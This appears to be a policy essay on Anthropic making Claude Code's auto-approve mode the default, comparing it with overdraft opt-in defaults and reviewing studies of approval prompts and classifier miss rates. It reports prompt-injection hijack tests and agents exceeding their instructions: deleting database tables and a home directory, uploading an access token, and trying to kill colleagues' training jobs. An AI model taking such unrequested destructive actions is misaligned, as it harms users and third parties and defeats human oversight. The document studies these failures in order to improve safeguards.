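The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's early tests, a fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut the false alarms to 0.4%, but it also cleared some actions that should have been blocked. In 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic judged the classifier a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

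Codex, a competing coding agent from OpenAI, has two similar modes, "Auto-review" and "Full Access". The second name suggests a benefit, whereas Anthropic's option for skipping permissions has a warning in its name. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each agent it tested, using malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read. When Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, 19% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8% in Auto-review mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current figure may differ.

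### How users left manual approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code users turned off manual approval, which was then the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The study appeared in February, before auto mode existed, so Anthropic's classifier was not approving actions for these users.

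Anthropic saw the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledged that some people may instead have been changing a default that never suited them. The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been readier to skip prompts even when they were new. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication on February 18 had averaged almost five a day.

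Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that people were moving from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. But the increase is limited evidence that users supervise carefully. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and many interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help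 to continue alone (7%).

Longer tasks also make it harder to approve each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who has to answer approval prompts can't leave the agent alone for that long.

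The February study used these patterns to argue that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but approving hundreds of steps is difficult.

In August, Anthropic published further figures on how people used the prompts and how they avoided them:

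- Users approved 97% of permission prompts.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, an instruction typed to the computer's operating system.
- As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed certain shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

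A narrow standing rule might allow only the command that runs a project's tests. A broad one might allow any Python program, and therefore almost any action, including deleting files or sending data elsewhere. Anthropic reported that 5% of users had allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. If those are shares of all active command-line users, as they appear to be, almost everyone with a standing rule had a broad one. Many people officially in manual mode had therefore given up much of its protection.

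The 97% approval rate is harder to interpret. Anthropic took it as a sign that many people were approving prompts without reading them, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. If only one prompt in 100 deserved a refusal, a careful user would approve 99%. The rate also excludes people who had turned the prompts off.

Anthropic reported that users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. This suggests that people think harder about plans, though many plan rejections may be requests for revision, since someone who rejects a plan can stay in planning mode and tell the agent what to change. Approval rates alone don't measure whether people notice danger, which Anthropic tested separately by planting dangerous commands among the prompts.

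The February and August figures measure different things, so the 25% for bypass mode does not mean that auto-approval had become less common. The earlier study sorted users by experience and counted sessions without any manual approval, while the August figure covers all interactive sessions and counts only those that began in bypass mode. By August, some users had also moved to auto mode.

All these figures come from Anthropic's records of its own products. They show that many users switched away from manual approval before the company changed the default, but they may not apply to users of other companies' agents.

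### How Anthropic changed the default

When Anthropic launched auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* called manual approval of every file write and shell command "a safe default" and described auto mode as a "middle path" between that and bypass mode. It still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments because the classifier could let some risky actions through.

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of March 23, 2026. At first it was available only on Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic added it to the individual Pro plan in May. In early June, it offered auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services (Anthropic, 2026). In each case, the user or organization had to opt in.

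Until July, Claude Code's menus called manual approval the "default" mode. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* show that it was renamed "Manual". About six weeks later, manual approval stopped being the default for most customers. The settings files still use the old name, so a user can set the default mode to "default" to start every session with manual approval.

On August 7, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and the Team plan would start in auto mode from August 14. On August 14, Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, that the change had taken effect. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the extra computing that the classifier uses.

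Anthropic's argument for auto mode changed between March and August. The launch post in March compared it mainly with bypass mode, which has almost no checks. In August, Anthropic compared it with how an average user handles approval prompts, and said it had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Anthropic also wanted the agent to be able to work for hours on large tasks without stopping. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

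Before August 14, Pro users who never opened the settings had to approve commands one by one. Auto mode then became the default, and the classifier made most of those decisions unless the user switched back. Auto mode sessions since then are weaker evidence of what users want, because they include people who made no choice.

Claude Code users can switch from auto mode back to manual mode for a single session by pressing Shift+Tab. They have to change a setting if they want manual approval in every session.

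### How Anthropic asked users to switch

The new default could not reach people who had already chosen another one, so Anthropic asked many of them to change. What a user saw in August depended on their existing settings:

- **No default chosen:** new sessions started in auto mode, and Claude Code displayed a notice the first time.
- **A different default chosen by the user:** the setting stayed in place, but Claude Code could ask once whether to replace it with auto mode. Declining left the setting unchanged.
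- **A default fixed by an administrator:** nothing changed.

Agreeing to the same question could loosen or tighten control over the agent, depending on the user's earlier setting. Users who had chosen manual approval would stop seeing most prompts, while actions that had run unchecked for users who had chosen bypass mode would now be checked. People with broad standing rules would also gain some protection, because auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run almost any code. Anthropic has not published how many users in each group saw the question or how they answered.

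Anthropic took two further steps in September, according to its release notes. On September 23, it added a recommendation to its "insights" usage report, with an estimate of how many recent prompts auto mode could have handled. On September 29, it extended the one-time question to people who use Claude through other companies' cloud services and to those who had turned off usage reporting.

Claude Code also offers auto mode when a prompt interrupts the user's work. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves that command and ends most prompts for the rest of the session. Claude Code omits the option when the user's own rules require a prompt, because that prompt would still appear in auto mode.

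Users face a similar choice when the agent presents a plan. They can usually approve the plan and use auto mode, approve it and review each edit manually, or keep planning. Auto mode is listed first.

According to the current documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, although it still asks when the user's instructions depend on an answer. The February study had described these questions as an important kind of oversight, and found that the agent asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user who switches to auto mode may therefore lose some of these questions as well as the approval prompts.

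### Enterprise customers and other apps

Anthropic initially kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through its programming interface or another company's cloud. It said this would give administrators time to review the change and that it planned to make auto mode these customers' default within about a month. On September 25, it made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on other companies' clouds. By September 28, auto mode was the default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a widely used code editor.

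Administrators can set a different default for their organization or disable auto mode. Sessions still start in manual mode if the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, or if they use an older model that doesn't support auto mode.

The change has been different for unattended runs, which a script starts with nobody present to answer a prompt. On September 29, Anthropic changed some of them to start in auto mode, but by late November it had returned them to manual mode. In that mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

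On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team customers. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organizations switched. The equivalent setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is called "Automatically approve". Anthropic's help page for administrators lists it as on by default for new tasks on the Pro, Max and Team plans and off by default on Enterprise plans. Enterprise employees can select it unless an administrator removes the option.

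There is less evidence for this wider change. Anthropic said it had used its tests to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the data in its August article covered only Claude Code. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and can often restore an earlier version if it doesn't. According to the February study, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so the habits of experienced programmers may be a poor guide to how well other users can supervise an agent that no longer asks for approval.

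## Does the overdraft case carry over to auto-approve modes?

The overdraft case carries over only in part. Like banks, agent vendors can reach users while they are choosing, and the choice is confusing. But a vendor earns no fee when its agent deletes the wrong files, and the protection users give up may be weak. In an Anthropic-funded study, people who approved commands one by one refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

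### Do the four conditions for a slippery default hold?

Willis's conditions are that the default has a motivated opponent, the opponent has access to the people choosing, the choice is confusing, and those people have no clear preference beforehand. The last three fit AI agents well, but it is harder to judge whether the first does.

Agent vendors can reach users more easily than banks could reach customers. Banks had to write, telephone or wait for a customer to visit a branch, whereas a vendor designs the screen on which the user decides. Claude Code, for example, can offer auto mode inside an approval prompt, when the user may be most tired of prompts.

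The choice is confusing partly because the text of a command may not reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That character also stands for the user's home directory, so the command, which a user could easily have approved, deleted that directory instead.

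Users may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

Preferences about particular actions are often unsettled too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 US adults who did not work in software. They first said how a simulated assistant should handle two examples each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They then supervised the assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

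One group of 35 then set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each category. In 66 of 140 cases, a participant had given different answers to the two examples in a category. Participants also changed their minds. They had earlier said the assistant should never take 56 of the unrequested actions that came up for approval, but they approved 24 of the 56.

Users of coding agents know well how much approval prompts annoy them. The prompts interrupt them every day, while serious damage is rare and may never have happened to them. Overdraft customers faced a similar imbalance when they weighed immediate reassurance against fees that might come later.

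### What do vendors gain from longer runs, and what do they risk?

A vendor's motive is to make its agent more useful and therefore easier to sell. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also found that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers chose to adopt it, so some of the difference may reflect how keen they already were on agents.

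Longer runs raise revenue directly when customers pay for each unit of computing, but a subscriber pays a fixed price and the vendor bears the extra cost. Some subscribers may buy a larger plan when they reach their limits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 39% had hit usage limits before completing a task.

Vendors don't publish estimates of what they lose when an agent does damage, so those losses are much less clear. They may lose customers and face bad publicity. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include 97 about Claude Code and 61 about OpenAI's Codex, although those counts partly reflect how many people use each product.

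Anthropic also uses its own agent, so it bears some of the damage itself. According to its internal incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. The company has made auto mode the default for its own staff, which is reasonable evidence that it believes the benefits outweigh the risks. But its engineers may be better than most customers at limiting or repairing damage.

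The earlier formula for when persuasion pays, p × R > c, can include these losses. For an agent vendor, the gain from one user who switches is roughly:

R = G − s × D

Here G is the extra revenue from longer runs, D is the average damage that switching causes, and s is the share of that damage that falls on the vendor. Suppose G is $100 a year, D is $150 and s is 10%. The vendor gains $85, while users and other people bear $135 of the damage. If s were 80%, the vendor would lose $20 and have no financial reason to encourage the switch.

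These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time users save, which could be worth more than the damage. They show only that a vendor can profit from a harmful switch without earning anything from the harm itself. The warning for Claude Code's bypass mode, which prompts the user to accept responsibility, is an attempt to keep s low.

### Where the two cases differ

Banks earned a fee from each overdraft, so preventing overdrafts reduced their income. British banks did little to promote text alerts that would have reduced their income from charges. An agent vendor has no similar reason to want accidents, and a reliable safety check makes its product more attractive.

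The two defaults also differ in how much they inconvenience the people who keep them. Most bank customers had not overdrawn recently, so the protective default did not inconvenience them, but manual approval affects nearly everyone who uses an agent for real work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said it defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

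In an experiment with 80 volunteers, described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional approval prompt and 33.2 seconds with a more informative one. At 100 prompts a day, that would be about 27 or 55 minutes. Programmers probably decide faster on familiar commands, but manual approval still takes long enough to drive people away without any sales campaign. In this respect it is more like the 12% retirement contribution rate that most employees soon left.

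Banks had to wear customers down with repeated requests, but an agent's own approval prompts wear users down without any marketing. This makes it harder to tell whether users switched to auto-approve because the vendor persuaded them or because they were dissatisfied with the prompts. A high rate of switching therefore isn't good evidence that a vendor manipulated anyone.

No law sets the default for AI agents, so a vendor can replace a default it dislikes, as Anthropic did in August 2026. The closest parallel is banks' automatic enrollment of customers in overdraft coverage before 2010, rather than the marketing that followed the consent rule. Willis's account of slippery defaults applies mainly to users who had already chosen another setting, because Anthropic still had to persuade them.

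Although Anthropic announced the change in advance, a user who never changes the settings has no more consented to auto mode than a bank customer in 2008 had consented to overdraft fees.

Agent errors can also hurt people who had no say in the setting, whereas an overdraft fee falls on the account holder or, at most, on someone who shares the account. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands, but if the user had chosen bypass mode, the commands could have destroyed colleagues' work.

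In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 32% of developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Even fully informed consent from such a developer would not cover the people who depend on those systems. This is a strong reason to let employers limit which modes their staff can use.

### Does manual approval protect users?

Frequent overdrafters who kept the default clearly saved money, although the amount is uncertain. The benefit of manual approval is less certain because a prompt prevents damage only if the user notices the problem and refuses.

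Anthropic tested this with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, and knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, which makes it possible to work out the remaining combinations:

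| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People might do better if they saw just a few prompts.

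Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This supports the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not using their own files, risked nothing and may have assumed that the environment was safe. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the classifier may have recognized them more easily. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, auto mode missed 17%, compared with 11% here.

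In most of the earlier misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built around ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported, particularly because auto mode did not check some file edits.

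Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Anthropic's safety system had flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

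These figures are not accident rates for ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Counting only the harm it flagged, the rates would be:

- manual approval: 1% × 6.3% = 6.3 per 10,000 sessions;
- auto mode: 3% × 2.4% = 7.2 per 10,000 sessions.

The ranking would then reverse. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so the comparison could be better or worse for auto mode than it appears. Users also chose their own modes, perhaps according to how risky their work was. Some people in manual mode probably had standing rules that let many commands run without a prompt, so the comparison may be weak evidence about users who reviewed every command.

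Anthropic sells the agent and published both results a week before changing the default. That is a reason to want independent evidence, and two other experiments found that people did considerably better:

| Study | People approving each action | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 adults outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
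| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is how often bad requests appeared. Someone who sees one every two or three prompts has more reason to stay alert than someone who has just approved dozens of harmless commands. The two independent experiments also used short sessions and everyday tasks such as email and shopping, rather than programming.

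Danger is rare in real work, which makes it closer to Anthropic's study, but people have more to lose than in any of the three experiments. A typical user who sees many prompts therefore probably catches fewer than half of dangerous commands, perhaps far fewer. The evidence doesn't show how well a careful expert would do.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them more attentive. Yan also tested a version in which an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all the unrequested ones, to the participant. This group refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than those who decided on all 18. Participants reported feeling in control whichever version they used, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

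Better prompts could help more. In the volunteer experiment, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave only a short description. The rate was 43.3% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they also saw their original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2% when the screen organized the same facts around the action's consequences, though this last drop could be due to chance. People took about twice as long to answer the more informative prompts and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

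Anthropic is therefore comparing auto mode with a fairly weak form of manual approval. That is the relevant comparison for people who face today's prompts, but it does not show that human review must perform so badly.

The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the results in *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This resembles Willis's conclusion that a protective default needs substantive limits behind it. A cap on overdraft fees applies whether or not a customer opts in, just as an agent without access to a live database can't delete it even if the user approves the command.

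Limits on access also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found this problem with sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can reach. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some agents ask whether to run it outside, and repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off.

### Who turns approval off?

The most troubling overdraft finding was that the customers who could have avoided the most fees by not opting in were the most likely to opt in. For agents, the equivalent would be that people who had already suffered damage were the most likely to turn off approval. No published data seem to link past damage to that choice. Anthropic could probably investigate this, because it can link a Claude Code user's requests across sessions, but its published figures group users by experience, not by past losses or by what their agents can access.

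The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who surveyed developers recruited through social media and an online research platform in August and September 2026. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. After the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds of doing so were still 2.76 times as high in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

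For six of seven types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These results resemble the overdraft pattern, because people who knew about the danger or were exposed to it were no more cautious.

But people who know about an incident may not have suffered one, and people who approve quickly may not have turned prompts off. The survey also can't show whether people learned of incidents before or after they started approving quickly. People who approve freely may hear about more incidents because they follow the subject closely, or they may rely on watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. Heavy overdrafters' opt-in rates were similarly ambiguous.

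One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents, while another had stopped paying attention because the permission requests were so similar. In their survey, 33.6% of the people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default.

An anonymized case in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) shows why exposure matters as much as the number of people who switch. Three developers on one team had turned off approval for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their agents could also reach live company databases, and two of the agents deleted tables from them. The developers had meant to rebuild these temporary tables, so the company lost nothing. But no check would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

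### Lessons for vendors

Vendors should weight the rate at which users switch to bypass mode by exposure to harm. The overall opt-in rate at large banks understated how much of the overdraft problem remained, because the customers who overdrew most were the most likely to opt in. An overall rate for bypass mode could mislead in the same way. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 agent sessions can reach a live system, and bypass mode is on in 50% of those and 22% of the rest. The overall rate is about 25%, but half of the most dangerous sessions have no check.

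Exposure is hard to measure, and inspecting every user's passwords and connected systems would create a privacy problem. Rough categories would avoid some of this. Auto mode already checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, so a vendor could report switching rates by categories like these without inspecting anything else.

TCF's bonuses and branch targets suggest that vendors should not reward staff for the number of users who switch to auto-approve. An employee with such a target has a reason to leave out the risks, whether speaking to customers or designing a screen for them. No evidence has emerged that agent vendors pay staff this way.

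A ban on such targets could also do harm, because a user who moves from bypass mode to auto mode gains protection. A vendor could instead judge its staff by how much serious damage and how many needless interruptions users experience. But damage is rare and often goes unreported, so interruptions could easily dominate the measure.

A refusal should also last, because some bank customers said they opted in partly to stop being asked. Claude Code asks only once whether to replace a user's chosen default, but it can keep offering auto mode in its approval prompts. Users who decline should be able to turn that offer off.

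However, agents change much faster than overdraft coverage did. A person who turned down an early version of auto mode might want the current one, and a person in bypass mode would be safer switching to it. A vendor could reasonably ask again after a major change, as long as it explained what was different.

A vendor also needs to make sure its software follows the earlier answer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode. If the file includes that setting, Claude Code ignores it and uses the built-in default instead of the user's personal setting. That default is now auto mode, so a user who had chosen manual approval could apparently still start in auto mode when opening such a project.

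Manual approval should remain fully usable for people who want it, whether or not it is the default. Regulation E required banks to give customers who declined coverage the same account and features as those who opted in. For an agent, this would mean offering the same models and tools in manual mode as in auto-approve mode, and removing prompts that serve no purpose.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that shows how a vendor might do the second part. It holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, and interrupts the work only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

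No design can make manual approval as convenient as auto mode, since a person who wants to decide each step can't leave the agent to work alone. Holding changes back for a final review works only for actions that can wait. It can't recall a sent email or a leaked password, and the review could become another screen that people approve without reading.

Finally, vendors should confirm when a user has turned on auto-approve, as banks had to after an opt-in, and make the change easy to reverse. The confirmation should list the kinds of action that will now run without the user's approval and offer a way to restore the approval prompts permanently. In Claude Code, the keyboard shortcut restores them only for the current session.

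Confirmation alone may achieve little, since few bank customers later revoked their consent. An agent could also regularly show its user the most consequential actions it has taken without approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of their agents' activity. But many might not read it, since 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

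Switching back also can't undo what an agent has already done. Among the damaging cases whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved some permanent loss, often of personal files without a backup or work not yet saved to the project's history. A vendor that makes approval easier to give up would therefore help these users more by saving a copy of their files before the agent starts than by letting them switch back.
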